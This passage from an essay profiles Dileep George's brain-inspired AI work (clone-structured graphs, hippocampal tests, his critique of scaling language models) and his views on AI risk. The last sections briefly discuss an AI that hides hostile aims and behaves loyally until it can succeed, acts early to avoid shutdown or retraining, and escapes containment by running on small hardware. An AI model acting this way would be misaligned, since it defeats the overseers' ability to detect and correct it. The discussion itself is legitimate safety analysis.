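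The CSCG represents the visible B with two hidden copies, called clones. Training links A to the first clone, which leads to C, and D to the second clone, which leads to E. Only the first clone becomes active after A, so the model predicts C with certainty. A-B-C and D-B-E now each have a probability of 50%, and A-B-E has a probability of zero.

A model that remembered the last two symbols could solve this example too, but it would fail if several Bs separated A from C. A chain of clones can preserve the difference for much longer.

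In *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps*, George, Rikhye and colleagues (2021) fix the maximum number of clones in advance. Training then estimates which clone was active at each step from the observations before and after it, and counts how often each clone led to each of the others. It repeats both until the links between clones settle. If there are *E* possible observations with *M* clones each, a standard model with the same number of hidden states must consider (*ME*)² links at each step. The CSCG considers only *M*², because an observation rules out every clone except its own.

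The full model also records the action between one clone and the next, which lets it learn maps. In one simulation, an agent wandered through a room with 48 locations but only four colours, so it could never tell its location from the colour underfoot alone. After 50,000 steps, the CSCG had recovered the layout perfectly. It did the same in an almost featureless room of 6 by 8 squares, but confused some locations in the middle of a similar room of 9 by 11.

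The researchers then trained a CSCG on separate walks through two rooms that shared a corner. It combined the rooms into one map and could plan a route between parts that no walk had connected. The first room also contained a decoy patch identical to the shared corner, and the model kept the two places separate. In another experiment, the CSCG reused the map of a familiar room in a new one with the same layout. After 20 steps around the edge, it found a shortcut through squares the agent had never visited.

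George and colleagues also compared the model with recordings from rats. Some hippocampal neurons respond differently at the same spot depending on the rat's route, and others depending on how many laps it has run. The model's clones behaved in both ways. The paper describes them as sequences of "content-free pointers", which connects the CSCG to the account of episodic memory that George gave Fridman.

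### Tests against hippocampal recordings

Those comparisons used findings already known when the team built the model. *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus* (Sun, Winnubst and colleagues, 2025), which George did not co-author, provided a harder test by following thousands of neurons in each of 11 mice as they learned.

The mice ran along a virtual corridor where an early visual cue indicated whether water would be at a near or a far point. Much of the corridor had identical grey walls. The cue corresponded to A or D in the earlier example, and the grey stretches corresponded to B.

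At first, neurons that responded to one grey stretch tended to respond to the others. With training, the activity patterns for the different stretches became almost unrelated. On average, the patterns for stretches within the same run separated first. Then the stretch before the far reward began to produce different activity on the two kinds of trial, followed by the stretch before the near reward.

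Only the CSCG consistently reproduced this order among the models the researchers tested. Transformers predicted the next sight accurately but did not develop separate patterns unless the researchers trained them to. Some recurrent networks reached the same final patterns in a different order. The order matters because many learning methods could produce the same final map.

This is the best evidence for any of George's models as an account of the brain. But it comes from one task, and some mice seem to have learned differently from the average. It also doesn't show that the hippocampus uses the CSCG's training method, and Sun and colleagues call for further work on how neurons could produce the same sequence of changes. Bingman's short commentary, *Emergence of orthogonal hippocampal representations during spatial learning* (2025), contrasts the result with a long period in which researchers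 tried to explain these neurons by the animal's position alone.

### Connecting the parts

The main weakness of George's design is that Vicarious demonstrated its parts separately. Researchers gave each part what another part was supposed to produce. The Schema Network received a ready-made list of objects, the cognitive programs started with working vision and a model of movement, and the CSCG received a clean symbol for each observation. In a complete system, errors in one part would pass to the next, and none of these experiments shows how well the design would work under those conditions.

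George acknowledged to Fridman that his team hadn't worked out all the connections between episodic memory and the rest of the architecture. He also said that perception should be built first but will be the last thing anyone fully solves, because it has to work together with cognition and language. That is a sensible reason to build rough versions of every part and improve them in turn, but it also makes the approach hard to refute, since he could blame any part's failure on the unfinished state of the others.

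*Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs for End-to-End Cognitive Map Learning from Image Sequences* (2026) has since narrowed one of the gaps by replacing the CSCG's clean symbols with raw images that never repeat exactly. It trains the model by gradient descent, the standard method in deep learning. In four simulated environments, 95% to 100% of the learned clones' activity matched a single place. George had told Fridman that researchers would find ways to combine neural networks with graphical models, and this model is an example.

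Language was the least developed part. In 2020, George said his team was only starting to connect it to the simulations, beginning with very simple examples in a simple world. None of the systems he had described by then could answer the question about Sally's nail.

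## His case against scaling language models, and his views on AI risk

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in the summer of 2020, was trained only on text. George discussed it on the Lex Fridman Podcast that August, and said he hadn't tested it and was relying on what others had posted on Twitter. He found it intriguing, but he had noticed that such models describe situations inconsistently and might, for example, have someone go up a hill to reach a valley. He expected GPT-3 to make fewer of these mistakes because it had more training data, but thought the underlying fault would remain.

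His argument has four steps:

1. Much of what people know about the world comes from experience, and nobody writes it down.
2. A program that learns from text therefore has a model of text, which is different from a model of the world.
3. The transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, is feedforward, and it cannot work out the effects of an action or what would have happened if things had been different.
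4. More data and bigger networks will make these models more impressive but will not produce AGI.

### Facts that nobody writes down

George's examples were that walking forwards is easier than walking backwards, that people have to open a door to go out, and that doctors wear underwear. Fridman objected that a program forced to compress enormous amounts of text might have to form something like concepts. For example, a program predicting thousands of stories about people leaving rooms would make fewer errors if it tracked which doors were open.

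George replied that this was impossible because "the information is not there". He then made an exception for cases where such a fact helped the program compress some other text, which conceded most of Fridman's point. Text contains the facts that doctors are people and that people wear underwear, so a program can infer that doctors wear underwear without ever reading that statement. George's premise is more convincing for knowledge that people rarely put into words, such as how tightly to grip a wet glass.

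### The comparison with Shannon

George also compared language models with the Markov chains that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used to model English. A first-order chain chooses each word according to how often it follows the previous one. A third-order chain uses the previous three words, and its output reads better. George said that a transformer has a more sophisticated model of "the text world", but that this is still only a model of text.

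The comparison fails when the tables get large. With an illustrative vocabulary of 10,000 words, a third-order chain needs a row for each of 10,000³ possible contexts, or a trillion rows. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and could use more than a thousand words of context at once. It had no room for a table of contexts that long, so it had to rely on regularities that carried over to contexts absent from its training data. The arithmetic doesn't show whether those were regularities of language or of the things language describes.

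### World models inside networks

Researchers have since looked for the answer inside the networks. In an early experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. They could still read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they edited that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position.

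Othello is simple enough that a list of moves records everything that happens in a game, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can learn facts that text leaves out. But it refutes the general claim that a program trained on sequences of symbols can only model the symbols.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, extend the case to large models, arguing that studies of their inner workings make it increasingly hard to describe them as mere imitators. They distinguish three levels of understanding: connecting different appearances of the same thing, keeping track of facts as they change, and replacing memorised facts with a compact procedure that generates them. *Language Models as World Models*, a CBMM talk at MIT, similarly argues that string manipulation became a less plausible explanation of models' behaviour once they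 could tell long stories about complicated, counterfactual worlds.

Other experiments support George. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys through Manhattan. The networks gave legal turns almost every time, but the street map implied by their answers contained roads that don't exist. A network trained on shortest routes failed on about a third of its journeys when occasionally forced to detour. A network trained on random routes did much better, which suggests that the variety of the training data matters as well as the network's design.

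In 2025, Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to physics by training a transformer on simulated orbits. It predicted the paths of planets accurately but had not learned Newton's law. When they adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied nonsensical laws of gravity that varied from one sample of solar systems to another.

Finding part of a world model in a network is much easier than showing that the model is complete. *AI World Models (Keyon Vafa)*, notes on one of Vafa's talks, quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who expects that anyone trying to explain 99.9% of a network's performance would face a long tail of miscellaneous details. George was therefore right that fluent predictions don't guarantee a world model, though he was wrong to rule out learning one from text.

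### Feedback and intervention

George's objection to feedforward networks accurately describes a single step of GPT-3, which produces each word or part of a word in one forward pass. But the model then adds that output to its input and runs again. Current models use this loop to generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, in which later steps can correct earlier ones or start again. This is a form of feedback, though it runs through the generated text instead of connections inside the network.

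His other objection was about causes. The burglar alarm from his account of explaining away shows what he meant by an intervention. With the figures used earlier, hearing the alarm raises the probability of a burglary from 1% to about 50%, but if the owner sets it off by hand, the probability stays at 1%. A system that learned only which events occur together would give the same answer in both cases.

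However, text contains many reports of interventions, including recipes, repair manuals and accounts of experiments. Companies also now train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is rewarded for success, and give them tools such as the ability to run code. When a model changes a line of a program and checks whether the error has gone, it is itself intervening.

These additions make George's conclusion about scaling hard to test. Leading systems also learn from images, so their successes don't show that scaling text would have been enough. Hadsell (2026), in *How Google DeepMind is researching the next Frontier of AI for Gemini*, describes work on representations that span several kinds of data, on weather forecasting, and on generated worlds that respond to the user and retain earlier events. AI companies have in effect accepted that text alone has limits, but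 they have mostly built on the transformer, while George thought causal reasoning would require a different family of models.

### AGI as an experimenter

George once joked on Twitter that people had a model that had read all of quantum mechanics and relativity, and were asking it to complete text and solve simple puzzles. He told Fridman that with a real AGI, people would ask it to form hypotheses, run experiments and revise the hypotheses based on the results.

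The closest test to this is ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026. A system has to explore an unfamiliar game without instructions, work out the goal and how the game behaves, and plan its actions. People could solve every game, while the best models at the time scored under 1%. Six months later, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. In November, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported 70.3% and 100% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

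The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning between requests. The large gap between the two scores supports George's view that intelligence needs more than a single forward pass. It also shows how much engineers could gain by preserving the reasoning.

In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The same month, METR, an independent AI evaluator, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Most of METR's tasks involve software.

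George had said that transformers were "only going to get so far", but he didn't say how far. These results go well beyond the text completion and simple puzzles he joked about, though they don't cover everything he described. Proofs don't require physical experiments, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of small artificial worlds. A laboratory scientist also has to decide what is worth measuring and cope with faulty instruments.

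After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

### The gaps Astera wants to fill

When Astera hired George in February 2026, its announcement listed things that current AI could not do, including planning over long sequences of actions, learning continuously from experience, learning from a handful of examples, and coping with situations unlike the training data. McCaleb wrote the announcement, so the list may not match George's own. McCaleb was also explaining why he was funding an alternative, which gave him a reason to emphasise the gaps.

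METR's results weaken the list's claim about long-range planning, and the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores weakens its claim about unfamiliar situations. The claim about continual learning has held up better. A model that keeps notes during a game can use them until the game ends, but this doesn't change its network the way experience changes a brain.

George's claim about learning from few examples has held up best. GPT-6 Astra can learn a new game quickly, but only after training on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. A system that reached the same ability from a childhood's worth of experience would be a real advance, even if language models reached AGI first.

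McCaleb accepts that scaling transformers will probably continue to produce results, but his main argument for the research is that concentrating so much investment on one approach leaves better ones unexplored. That is a good reason to fund several approaches, though it doesn't show that the brain is the best place to look for one. *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (Sussillo, 2026) describes how neuroscience and AI have grown apart and looks for places where they could reconnect.

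### What George has said more recently

George has compared language models to airships. He likens the companies that build them to the successful Zeppelin firms of the early 1900s, and researchers like himself to the Wright brothers, whose aircraft performed worse at first but eventually took over. The comparison explains how he can accept that language models are ahead and still expect another approach to win, but it would fit any rival approach that has not yet succeeded equally well.

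George gave a talk at a Simons Institute workshop on 2 April 2025, according to IVADO's *The Future of Language Models and Transformers* (2025). Asked whether language models understand, he said, "They understand in a way that's very different from how humans understand," according to a post he shared on Bluesky. In 2020 he had told Fridman that scaling would not produce understanding or meaning, so he had at least become willing to use the word "understand" for language models. In the talk, he still described language as a way to control other people's mental simulations.

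Chandra Sripada disagrees with George about how language models differ from people. On the Preposterous Universe episode *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026), he argues that the models have rediscovered many human ways of thinking, and he compares how people and models behave on tests from cognitive science. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a model could solve a problem by the same steps as a person even if its concepts came from text instead of from seeing and handling things.

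In March 2025, George (2025) asked how neuroscientists who call the brain too complex to understand could know that it isn't a large transformer. One researcher answered that the brain often uses top-down attention, which most transformers lack. George welcomed this as a hypothesis and asked for more. His demand was fair, and it applies to his own work too, because anyone who says that AI is missing something from the brain needs a theory of what the brain does.

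He also rejected the excuse that transformers win only because they suit existing computer chips. If someone could name a better algorithm, he said, building hardware for it would be "purely an engineering problem". That October he said that using AI to code a comics website felt magical at times, if he was willing to settle for "good enough".

### Consciousness and an AI that could wait

George told Fridman that the name Vicarious was also connected to consciousness. A mind that can simulate events can imagine another person's thoughts in the same way. He thinks consciousness arises when a mind models itself in this way.

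Fridman said this sounded more like self-awareness. It left out what philosophers call the hard problem, why being a mind feels like anything at all. George didn't answer this objection, which is serious because a program could keep an accurate record of its own workings without anyone thinking it had feelings. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, argues that researchers cannot currently settle directly whether AI can be conscious, because they have no generally accepted theory of consciousness. George returned to the subject in November 2025 in a question-and-answer blog post, "AI consciousness, qualia, and personhood", about whether AIs can be conscious and should be considered persons.

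Fridman also suggested that intelligence might depend on knowing that life will end. George saw no reason for this to apply to AI, because people can copy an artificial system along with its memories. This was also why he wasn't very worried about an AI wanting to kill all humans, and he joked that an AI that doesn't die could "just wait".

Patience would remove one of an AI's motives for violence only if waiting were safe. People could switch off or retrain the AI while it waited, which might give it a reason to act sooner.

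### Keeping AI as a tool

Daniel Faggella, the host of The Trajectory, wants his guests to consider what kind of intelligence would be a worthy successor to humanity. The title of George's episode gives his position as "Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor". He suggested several times that AI would develop gradually enough for people to notice problems and adapt.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AGI, published a long reply in 2024. He agrees with George that AGI will probably come from something like the cortex's learning algorithm rather than from language models, and he is also unenthusiastic about regulating large training runs. But he thinks safety needs planning ahead even if they are both right about the technology.

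Byrnes doubts that people could keep AGI as a tool. An owner might prefer to run a business personally and ask an AGI for advice, but a competitor could let AGIs found and run thousands of businesses at once, and would make far more money. People could easily evade laws against this by hiring someone to sign the paperwork.

Byrnes also thinks there may be little time to adapt. Few people would worry about George's methods while they performed worse than language models. If the methods overtook those models, companies could quickly apply the chips, software and engineers they already had. Byrnes guesses that the time between the world taking notice and serious danger could be a couple of years or even zero, though this depends heavily on how much work remains after the first impressive results.

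His point about warning signs doesn't depend on that guess. People planning a coup often behave loyally until they expect to succeed, and a capable AI with hostile aims could do the same. George's remark about waiting creates a problem for his own plan, because a more patient AI gives people fewer early problems to notice.

Byrnes's main request is that researchers work out how to give a brain-like AGI safe motives before they work out how the cortex learns. George has since published a post about the risks of not building AGI. Those risks are a good argument against abandoning AGI, but Byrnes isn't proposing that. Working on motives first would still delay AGI's benefits, so the two men's priorities conflict in practice.

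### Whether a brain-like AI would share human values

McCaleb suggests that AI based on biological intelligence could be "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive". This is plausible, because a system that divided the world into the same objects people do would be less likely to misunderstand an instruction. Each node in George's models also represents something specific, such as an edge or a letter, which makes the reasoning easier to inspect.

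But an AI could understand exactly what people want without caring about it. Byrnes points out that human drives such as hunger, curiosity and affection depend largely on the hypothalamus and brainstem, older structures beneath the cortex. George has concentrated on the cortex, thalamus and hippocampus. None of the parts he described to Fridman would set an AI's goals, and he said that understanding how the world works lets someone "pursue whatever goals you want".

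Byrnes expects that a system built only from an account of the cortex would need to get its goals from somewhere else. He gives the example of a game-playing program that always receives a reward of zero, which would act at random forever and never become kind. Even a complete copy of the brain's design might not be enough to make a system kind, since some highly capable people have little concern for others.

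A brain-like system may also not be easier to inspect. Astera interviewed a former neuroscientist who now studies the inner workings of AI and said that this work has in many ways progressed further than neuroscience. Researchers can record and alter every unit of an artificial network, which they cannot do in a brain. Astera doesn't seem to be relying on natural alignment alone, as the site menu on its *Careers* page lists AI safety as a separate area of work.

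The efficient learning that George and Astera most want to copy could make a dangerous system harder to control. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like AGI might eventually run on a single gaming computer, in which case governments couldn't contain it by watching large data centres. Astera has also promised to share its research openly. That would help outside researchers find safety problems, but if they found one after publication, Astera couldn't withdraw the method.
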